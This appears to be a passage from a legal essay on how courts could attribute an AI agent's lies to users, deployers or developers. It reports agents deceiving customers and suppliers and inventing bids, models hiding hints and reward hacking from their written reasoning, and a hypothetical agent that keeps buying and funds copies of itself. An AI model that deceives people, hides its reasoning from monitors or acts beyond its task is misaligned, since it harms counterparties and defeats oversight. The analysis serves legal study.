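The average is less useful to a court. A system that scores 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else averages 3.2, as does one that scores 4 for foresight and 3 for everything else. Both are at level 3, but only the second anticipates the harm it may cause, which could matter a great deal if the dispute is about knowledge. The score also describes a system's general behaviour, whereas the heater buyers need to explain one particular lie.

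### From the software's goal to a person's intent

Ward and colleagues treat intention as depending on what the person or system believes. They discuss an old philosophical example in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way, he is so nervous that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but did not intend to kill him by running over the pedestrian.

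The behavioural test cannot measure such beliefs directly. Ward and colleagues prove that it gives the same answers as the belief-based definition if the system responds in the best possible way to every change in its environment and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4 came close enough to meeting these conditions for the test to be informative, but accept that it is unclear how far language models meet the first. An agent that signs a two-year towel contract nobody wanted, or sends the police an invented tip, is not responding in the best possible way to its task. The test is therefore least reliable for the erratic conduct that often leads to a dispute.

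Even a perfect test of the heater agent would not show what the shopkeeper intended. Ward and colleagues hold that whoever intends an end also intends the steps needed to reach it, but this applies to the steps in that person's own plan. The shopkeeper planned only to let the agent sell heaters.

The same definition applies to her directly. Suppose she considered telling the agent not to lie, but left the instruction out because she expected lies to sell more heaters. If customers were going to be misled anyway, including the instruction would have lost her no sales, so misleading them was part of her reason for leaving it out. Under the definition, she intended the deception even though she never chose the words. If she left the instruction out because it never occurred to her that the agent might lie, she did not intend the deception. The agent would have received the same prompt in both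 cases, so measurements of its behaviour would not distinguish them.

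## What test results and reasoning records can prove

A court might be able to distinguish the two cases using records about the shopkeeper herself. Suppose the platform's edit history shows that an early draft of her instructions included the line "do not make claims about safety tests", and that she deleted it after a slow week. The court could infer that she had thought about false safety claims and decided to allow them. If no draft contained such a line, the court could more easily believe that the problem never occurred to her.

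### Instructions and permissions

An AI agent's instructions come from several people. The deployer writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and the user adds the task. The model also reads web pages and emails as the agent works, and strangers sometimes plant commands in them. A complete log records the source of each passage, so it can show whether the text that led to a false claim came from the platform, the shopkeeper or a customer.

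Instructions such as system prompts are good evidence of who acted and what that person intended, because a human usually wrote them before anything went wrong. But a system prompt that tells the agent to "reassure customers who worry about safety" proves that the platform wanted customers reassured, and doesn't by itself prove that it wanted the agent to lie to them.

An agent's permissions prove less than its test results or reasoning records. A $10,000 spending limit shows how much the agent could spend, but it is better evidence of carelessness than of intent, because the deployer may just have accepted the default.

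### What the developer knew before release

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing their tests and results. Suppose the card for the heater agent's model reported that it invented product certificates in 3% of simulated sales conversations. The buyers could use this to show that the developer could have foreseen this kind of lie, which would support a negligence claim. To prove recklessness, they would also need to show that someone at the company knew of the result and released the model without reasonable safeguards.

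The card is weaker evidence against the shopkeeper, unless something such as an email shows that she knew what it reported.

In American federal courts, the hearsay rule generally stops a party from using an out-of-court statement to prove that it is true. The rule does not cover a developer's own statement when an opponent uses it against the developer. The buyers could also use the card to prove that the shopkeeper had read a warning, because that does not depend on whether the warning was accurate.

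Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant cannot prove a company's negligence by pointing to safety measures it took after an accident. Anthropic's decision to cut off live internet access after the false homicide tip would therefore not count as proof of negligence. But several appeals courts allow claimants to use a company's investigation reports, because investigating an accident is not itself a safety measure.

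### Why the agent chose the lie

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. If the heater agent had written "no test on file, but saying it passed will close the sale", the buyers would have strong evidence that it lied in order to sell. An agent in the vending machine simulation was this explicit when it listed contacting a rival about prices as a task for the day.

A model's written reasoning can leave out what drove its choice. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A too often on new questions. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations that models gave for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

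Later models, trained to reason at length, did better but still left a lot out. For *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. When the hint presented the answer as information from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The researchers also trained models on tasks with a flaw in the scoring. The models exploited the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

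These figures probably overstate the problem for complicated misconduct, because a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested hints that took several steps of reasoning to use, the models almost always wrote out how they had used them. An elaborate fraud is therefore more likely to leave written traces than a one-sentence lie about a heater.

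A model may also have limited ability to censor its reasoning deliberately. In *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues asked models to follow rules about what they wrote, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules 2.7% of the time in its reasoning and 61.9% of the time in its final answers.

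Training can make a model's reasoning records less reliable as evidence. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a monitoring program caught 95% of a model's cheating on coding tasks when it could read the model's reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the model's actions. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without mentioning it. A court would therefore need to know whether the developer had trained the model on the content of its reasoning.

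An explicit plan to deceive is fairly good evidence of why an agent lied, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the lie was an accident. Neither is direct evidence of the shopkeeper's intent.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers study the numerical activity inside a model, which may reveal what its written reasoning omits. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal path estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model instead described the standard method of carrying the one.

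The same work found something closer to a goal. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, it represented a word that could end the line, "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. However, their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages, as a customer would, and did not find it.

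The researchers could check the teams' answers because they had planted the objective, but a court would have no such check. In the heater case, the court would also learn little from finding that the agent represented a sales goal, since the shopkeeper had given it one. The buyers would need to show that this goal produced the false claim in a particular conversation, which is much harder than finding the goal somewhere in the model.

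### Running the task again

Experts can test causation more directly by replaying the task. Suppose the buyers blame the instruction to "overcome every objection" in the platform's system prompt. An expert replays one customer's conversation 100 times with that instruction and 100 times without it, keeping everything else the same. The agent invents a safety test in 40 of the runs with the instruction and 5 of the runs without it.

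The difference is 35 percentage points, or roughly 24 to 46 after allowing for chance. This is strong evidence that the instruction generally makes the lie more likely in this kind of conversation.

The but-for test asks whether this lie would have happened without the instruction. If the replays are representative, 40 of every 100 such conversations contain the lie with the instruction, and 5 would contain it without. At most 5 of those 40 lies would therefore have happened anyway. The share that depended on the instruction is at least:

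(0.40 − 0.05) / 0.40 = 0.875, or 87.5%

Allowing for chance, that minimum could be as low as about 70%. Either figure is above the civil standard of more likely than not. In toxic exposure cases, some American courts accept evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk of an illness, and here the instruction increased the risk of a lie eightfold. In a criminal trial, though, a one-in-eight chance that the lie would have happened anyway could leave a reasonable doubt.

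The calculation also cannot show whether the lie this customer received was one of the 35 or one of the 5. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a case about asbestos, several judges of the UK Supreme Court warned against relying on statistics alone to prove what caused one person's illness. The case for causation would be stronger if the log showed that the agent quoted the instruction in its reasoning just before it lied.

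There may be no definite answer to what the same run would have done without the instruction. Models usually choose their words partly at random, and removing the instruction changes the odds of every later word. Turning off the randomness doesn't always make a run repeatable. In 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, sent the same request to a model 1,000 times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers, mainly because the server's calculations varied slightly with how many requests it was handling at once.

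The comparison should also match the alleged fault. If the buyers say the platform was careless because nobody checked safety claims, the expert should rerun the events with a check added, rather than with an instruction removed. Whatever the comparison, the replay tests what the words caused, not what their author wanted.

A useful replay requires someone to have kept:

- the exact version of the model, its safety filters and the software that ran it in a loop;
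- every instruction, stored memory and file that the model received;
- the settings, including the amount of randomness and the limit on reasoning;
- the description of each tool and every response it returned;
- the messages from customers or other agents, in order.

Saved tool responses cover only the steps that the agent took the first time. If the agent opens a different web page in a replay, someone has to simulate that page, and an agent that recognises a simulation may behave differently. Old models can also become unavailable. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That promise doesn't cover other companies' logs and tool responses. Chiappetta and Mahari recommend structured logging, which would preserve much of that material, for systems with stable goals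 and limited autonomous planning.

### Whether a court will admit it

An expert who presents a replay in an American federal court must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, reliably applied. The rules are less clear when no expert testifies. No existing rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator, an example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026).

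In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 that would have applied Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence presented without an expert. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered the problem, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The American Association for Justice, which represents claimants' lawyers, objected that the rule might also apply to routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage.

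The advisory committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that the new draft would normally require an expert to show how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. Under the draft commentary, judges would ask what records the system keeps, what it deletes, whether anyone can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing party has access to the system.

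The committee chose to consult technology experts first rather than publish the new draft for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. According to Brinsa's *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (2026), the committee met again in Boston on 15 October and opened with a panel on deepfakes. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the whole project.

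Even if the judiciary adopted Rule 707, it might not apply to much of an agent's record. The heater buyers would offer the agent's message to prove that the agent made the claim, not that the claim was true, so they would mainly have to prove that the message was genuine. They would, however, rely on the agent's reasoning as an accurate account of why it lied. Even so, the draft rule covers only evidence that would count as expert testimony if it came from a human witness, and a sales clerk needs no expertise to explain her own lie. The rule would apply more clearly if the buyers had another AI system analyse the log and offered its conclusion without an expert witness.

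Bellin would instead extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. The buyers would then need an exception to admit the agent's reasoning as proof of why it lied. An existing exception covers a person's statement of her current motive or plan, but the experiments on omitted hints are a reason to hesitate before extending it to software. Furman reports the committee's view that hearsay law is a poor fit, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. But courts already admit some statements by people who have died, so this objection is not decisive. Rule 707 has a similar weakness. LCJ, a group of civil defence lawyers and companies, asks in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* how an opponent could test AI evidence at trial if no expert is there to answer questions.

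### Who holds the records

The heater buyers have little evidence beyond their own chats. The shopkeeper has her instructions, the platform has the system prompt and the logs, and the developer has the model and any unpublished tests. Some developers keep the full text of a model's reasoning and show customers only a summary.

A court can order companies to share such records. In the *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered the company in May 2025 to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, and later to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. If a company loses electronic records it should have kept for a lawsuit, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a federal court to remedy the harm. The court may tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable, but only if the company meant to deprive its opponent of them. A platform that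 routinely deletes its logs after 30 days, before anyone has complained, may face no penalty. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more generous to claimants because of its presumption of a defect.

Defendants may need the records just as badly. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches, relying on shortfalls recorded by its Horizon accounting system. English courts presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and the Post Office failed to disclose evidence of Horizon's faults. In 2021 the Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions. A shopkeeper accused of telling her AI agent to lie would face a similar problem if only the developer had the tests showing that the model invents safety certificates without being told to.

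## How much discretion the instrument rule can bear

A pump manufacturer tells its purchasing system to obtain 500 components by Friday at no more than $40 each. A seller quotes $44. The system falsely replies that a rival has offered the same part at $38, and the seller, thinking the market has fallen, agrees to $39. He could have sold the parts elsewhere for $44, so the lie cost him $2,500.

Bluffing is a normal part of bargaining, but inventing a specific offer can be grounds for a lawsuit. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord for falsely claiming that someone else had offered a higher rent.

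The pump firm is the user. A second company, the deployer, runs the purchasing service, and a third, the developer, built the software. In the table below, the order, the lie and the loss stay the same, but the system has more discretion in each row. The five steps are only for comparing cases, and no court or statute uses them.

| How the system comes to send the false offer | Whose act | Whose intent or knowledge | Who caused the loss |
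|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A coded rule sends it whenever a quote exceeds $40 | User's | Whoever ordered the rule, or knew of it and used it | User, and whoever supplied the rule |
| 2. A program learns which of ten fixed messages to send | User's | Whoever listed the message expecting false use; otherwise recklessness at most | User, and whoever wrote the list |
| 3. An AI agent writes its own messages | User's | Nobody's, unless a person saw the lie or knew to expect it | Usually user and deployer; developer if it should have prevented the lie |
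| 4. The agent sets sub-goals and enlists other agents over several days | User's for agents working only for it; doubtful for outsiders' agents | Usually nobody's | Deployer or developer more readily than user, but hard to prove |
| 5. The agent pursues a goal nobody assigned | User's in contract; doubtful otherwise | Nobody's | Developer or deployer, if this kind of conduct was foreseeable |

Of the three attributions, the mental state is the first to fail, as soon as the agent tells a lie that nobody wrote. The act is still attributable to the firm at much higher levels of discretion.

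### A lie that somebody wrote

If the firm's purchasing manager ordered the coded rule, she is in the same position as Michael Coscia, who commissioned his decoy orders. The firm sent the message, she intended the deception, and the deception cost the seller money.

But suppose the developer added the rule to make its product look effective, and the firm knew nothing about it. The firm still made the contract through the program. Only the developer had the guilty knowledge, so a prosecutor might argue that it used the firm as an innocent agent, much as the mother in *Michael* used the nurse. The act and the mental state can therefore belong to different companies even when the software has no discretion.

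In the second row, the program chooses from ten messages, including "we have a lower offer elsewhere". It has learned by trial and error that this message brings prices down, so it sends it whether or not an offer exists. A person wrote the message, and on some days it would be true. A court can ask why it was on the list, just as the judges in *Quoine* asked why Boonen had chosen a fallback price of ten bitcoin. The author may have expected the program to use it falsely, or may have forgotten to link it to a record of real offers. Forgetting would be careless, because he could have checked all ten messages in a few minutes. If he saw the danger and left the link out anyway, that would be reckless.

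### A lie that nobody wrote

An AI agent that writes its own messages has no such list. The agent first wrote the sentence about the $38 offer when the seller's price was an obstacle to completing its task.

The message is still the firm's, because it came from the firm's account and helped the firm get its components. The agent's choice would not normally break the chain of causation, at least on the UK legal statement's approach. But no person knew that the offer was false.

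That gap can also help the seller. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which applies in England and Wales, a party that induces a contract with a false statement must generally pay for the resulting loss unless it proves that it believed the statement and had reasonable grounds to. Nobody at the firm believed in the rival offer, because nobody had thought about it. The lack of a mental state therefore counts against the firm here, though it would help the firm in a fraud trial, where the prosecution has to prove knowledge.

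Closer supervision can change the answer even if the agent stays the same. If the purchasing manager reads the message and approves it knowing that there is no rival offer, she has the knowledge that fraud requires. If her screen shows only "Continue negotiating? Yes/No" and she clicks yes, she has learned nothing about the lie.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) warn that people may stop paying attention and approve whatever an agent proposes. They also point out that an agent that needs only one simple approval to start earning money is about as risky as one that needs none.

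Known risk matters too. TechRepublic reports that Claude Opus 5 invented supplier bids in the vending machine simulation, almost exactly the lie in this case. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three newer models, told to make as much money as they could, also deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for.

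A deployer who had read these results could expect an agent to lie to a seller eventually, which supports a negligence claim and perhaps recklessness. But the pump firm's task is less open-ended than making as much money as possible, so the tests do not show how often an agent with a price limit would lie. A complaint would be stronger evidence. If another seller had told the deployer last month about an invented offer, and the deployer had left the agent running unchanged, someone at the deployer would have known what this agent did in this service. If the complaint had gone to the firm, the firm would have had that knowledge instead.

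This lie is also fairly easy to prevent. A real offer usually leaves an email or a quotation, so the deployer could block any message that mentions a rival offer unless one is on file. The firm could forbid false claims, but it probably could not build that check. Gabison and Xian argue more generally that users may be unable to spot an agent's defects or change how it works, while providers cannot foresee every use. They suggest that the parties divide the risk by contract once the law has made their starting positions clear. Such a contract would settle who pays in the end, but it should not limit the claim of a seller who never signed it.

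### Other agents and other goals

In the fourth row, the agent works for three days. It splits the order into finding sellers, collecting quotations and negotiating, and creates another agent for each job. The negotiating agent asks for "a comparable quotation at $38". The quotations agent produces one on the letterhead of a company that does not exist.

All these agents are still the firm's instruments, because the firm's instruction started them and they work only on its order. Computer science terms can obscure this. Feng and colleagues define a user as any human or AI that makes the initial request for an agent's services, so the negotiating agent counts as a user of the quotations agent. Legal responsibility has to be traced further back, to a person or company that can be liable.

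If an outside research service supplied the forged quotation, it is less clear whose act the forgery is. The service's agent is an instrument of the company that runs it, but the agent was also carrying out a request from the firm's agent. In *Amazon v Perplexity*, the court had to choose between a customer and one supplier, whereas this case could involve four or five companies. If an employee of the research service noticed that the quotation was fake and sent it anyway, that informed choice might break the causal link to the firm.

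Gabison and Xian suggest that a firm that chooses the first agent badly is liable for negligent selection, but that when the first agent selects another, the issue is more likely to be negligent supervision. This makes sense because the firm never chose the quotations agent. But hardly anyone could read three days of messages between programs, so in practice the duty to supervise would mean having automatic checks, which the deployer is better placed to run.

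Mukherjee and Chang point out a related problem in copyright law, where vicarious liability depends partly on a defendant's right and ability to supervise the infringement. A user who cannot oversee her agents may therefore escape that liability. A similar rule for purchasing would reward the firm for choosing a system it could not monitor.

In the last row, the agent delivers the components on Friday and then keeps buying. It invents more rival offers, resells the parts and spends the profit on computing time for copies of itself. The example is hypothetical, but Blycha and colleagues cite research published by Anthropic in October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre.

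The seller dealt with the firm's account in the usual way, so a court would probably hold the firm to the extra contracts unless he should have realised that something was wrong. The firm would be bound because the seller reasonably relied on its account, and no longer because it was getting something it wanted through the agent. This is close to the agency-law rule that protects people who rely on an agent's apparent authority.

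Outside contract, calling the agent's conduct the firm's act becomes artificial. An employee who pursued her own project would be outside the scope of her employment, but the instrument rule has no such limit. Taken literally, it would make every later purchase by every copy of the agent the firm's own act, even after the firm had tried to shut the agent down. *Mirvahedy* suggests a better approach. The Henleys had to pay for what their horses did after escaping, but nobody treated the horses' conduct as the Henleys' own. The seller could similarly claim against the developer or deployer for failing to contain the agent, if agents were known to behave this way.

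### What the published scales measure

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes newer scales by what they track, such as how well the agent performs tasks, its role or its user's role.

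*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) summarises the best-known scale, the six levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE. At level 0 the human does all the driving. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car drives itself in certain conditions while the driver stands ready to take over, and at level 5 it never needs a driver.

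The SAE scale describes how a car and a human divide the task of driving. This works because the task changes little from level to level. A level 5 car needs less help than a level 2 car, but it has no more freedom to choose where to go or to deceive anyone. The pump firm's five systems differ mainly in that kind of freedom, which the scale was not designed to measure.

Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At the next three, she is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who deals only with obstacles and important decisions. At the highest level, she is an observer who can only watch or switch the agent off. Their running example uses the same model, tools and request at every level to show that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability.

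This scale is useful for measuring supervision but much less useful for measuring discretion. The coded rule that sends the false offer could run unattended all night, which would put it at the highest level even though it decides nothing. Feng and colleagues accept this sort of result, describing an agent that can use only a calculator but is highly autonomous because it runs unsupervised in the background. An agent that forges quotations but asks the manager to approve the final order would be one level lower.

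Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four separate scales, each from 0 to 5. They cover autonomy, efficacy (how much the agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both score 3 for autonomy, even though AlphaGo can only play Go. The other scales separate them:

| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
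| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |

Goal complexity is the closest of the four to discretion over means, because it measures how far an agent can break a goal into smaller ones and balance them. But its top level covers both interpreting an unclear objective and generating goals without limit. A court would need to separate these, because an agent that reads "obtain 500 components" too broadly is still working for the firm, while one that buys parts to fund its own copies is not.

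The fraud case depends on what the person knew, and no scale measures that. The user's role comes closest, because it indicates what she had a chance to see. The scales are more useful for deciding how much care a company should have taken. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the levels from Feng and colleagues and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the maximum level at which an agent may operate, with the developer renewing the certificate when the agent's tools or surroundings change. A deployer who ran an agent above its certified level would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

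### Whether there is a threshold

Seng and Tan would treat all five systems as instruments unless one of them amounted to what they call Strong AI. They argue that unpredictability is not evidence of autonomy. Their example is the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course 37 seconds after launch and was lost. The cause seemed unknown at first but turned out to be a simple software bug.

Seng and Tan use "Strong AI" in two ways. In one passage it means software that can solve an arbitrarily wide range of tasks, including new ones. Elsewhere it requires something like human subjective experience. Today's general-purpose agents may be close to meeting the first definition, but a court would have no way to test for the second. Seng and Tan also say that even a conscious program could not be a legal agent unless the law gave it personality. Legal agency would then depend on a legislature's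 decision, whatever the software could do.

This approach makes the firm liable for its own failure to take care in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring the agent. Its practical advantage is that the seller does not have to prove that the software did anything legally wrong. A failure to take care is enough for negligence, but it does not establish the knowledge required for fraud.

Blycha and colleagues don't need a threshold. For them, autonomy matters because of what it makes foreseeable, and each published incident adds to what a deployer ought to expect. They extend this to "shadow" AI, agents that employees use without the company's approval. They argue that because such use is widespread, a director ought to know about the risk even if she has never heard of the particular agent. If a junior buyer at the pump firm had connected her own agent to the company's email, the firm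 could not easily plead ignorance.

Blycha and colleagues also report a case that may test what developers must do about known risks. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over several alleged cyberattacks, including the intrusion into Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and misled the public about safety. On those allegations, the main question is what OpenAI knew and did, and its models' autonomy matters only as part of that question.

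This view explains the last column of the first table better than a threshold does, because foreseeability changes gradually as evidence accumulates. It does not explain the column on mental states, because expecting lies in general is not the same as knowing about a particular lie.

Others think open-ended agents need a legal category of their own. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) argues that calling an AI agent a tool ignores features that matter for regulation, such as its ability to negotiate contracts independently. The paper's argument against full personhood draws on Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who warn of "responsibility laundering", in which people shift blame onto an artificial person. Idaho and Utah have ruled out legal personality for AI by statute. One intermediate option, which the paper takes from Novelli, is a "legal actor" that can bear duties without a person's full rights.

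Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, imagines the law treating an AI agent first as an artifact, then as a minor, and only later as a responsible individual. For now, Burgess would leave ultimate responsibility with the agent's owner. Treating the agent as a minor would not help the seller much, because at common law parents do not have to pay for a child's wrong merely for being parents, and an agent usually has no money of its own.

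Roman law dealt with that problem through a fund called the *peculium*. Mukherjee and Chang describe how a slave, who was not a legal person, could trade with it. The master was fully liable for a transaction he had ordered, but liable only up to the fund's value for one connected with the fund. If the pump firm gave its agent a fund of $20,000, enough for 500 components at $40, the seller could recover his $2,500 without proving what anyone knew. But a seller who had lost $50,000 would recover at most $20,000, and the firm would have a reason to keep the fund small. A separate category would therefore need a compulsory minimum fund, insurance or a human guarantor. Even then, it would determine only who pays, not whether anyone had committed fraud.

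### Designing around the line

Any legal threshold gives companies a reason to design their products to fall on the side with less liability. If a user stopped being liable once her agent chose its own means, the pump firm would benefit from removing its approval steps and giving vaguer instructions. If crossing the same threshold brought strict liability, the deployer could add an approval prompt that nobody reads, or split the agent into several programs that each fall below the threshold. Both changes are easy because, as Feng and colleagues show, a developer can alter an agent's level of autonomy without altering what it can do. Splitting the agent might also affect a jury. In Carro and Lagnado's experiment, people saw the user as much less of a cause when the story divided the AI into two components.

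Banking law has had this problem with its $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions. Some customers split their withdrawals to avoid the report, as the customer in *Bank of New England* did. In 1986 Congress made it an offence to split transactions for that purpose. A similar rule for AI could count all programs working on the same task as one agent. Applying it would be harder than adding up withdrawals, because a court would have to decide where one task ends and another begins.

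Avoiding strict liability can still help sellers, however, if the deployer does it by having someone properly check every claim about a rival offer. Thresholds based on the presence of an approval button or the number of programs are dangerous because a deployer can avoid them without reducing the risk. A better threshold would depend on what the agent can do to other people without a check, such as sending them factual claims or committing them to pay.

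Such a threshold would also be safer for triggering precautions than for deciding whose act the agent's conduct was or who intended it. For example, a statute could require any service whose agents negotiate unsupervised to keep their messages and check the offers the agents cite against those on file. The deployer could avoid that duty only by supervising the negotiations or having people conduct them. The seller could still try to prove from the messages that someone knew about the lie.
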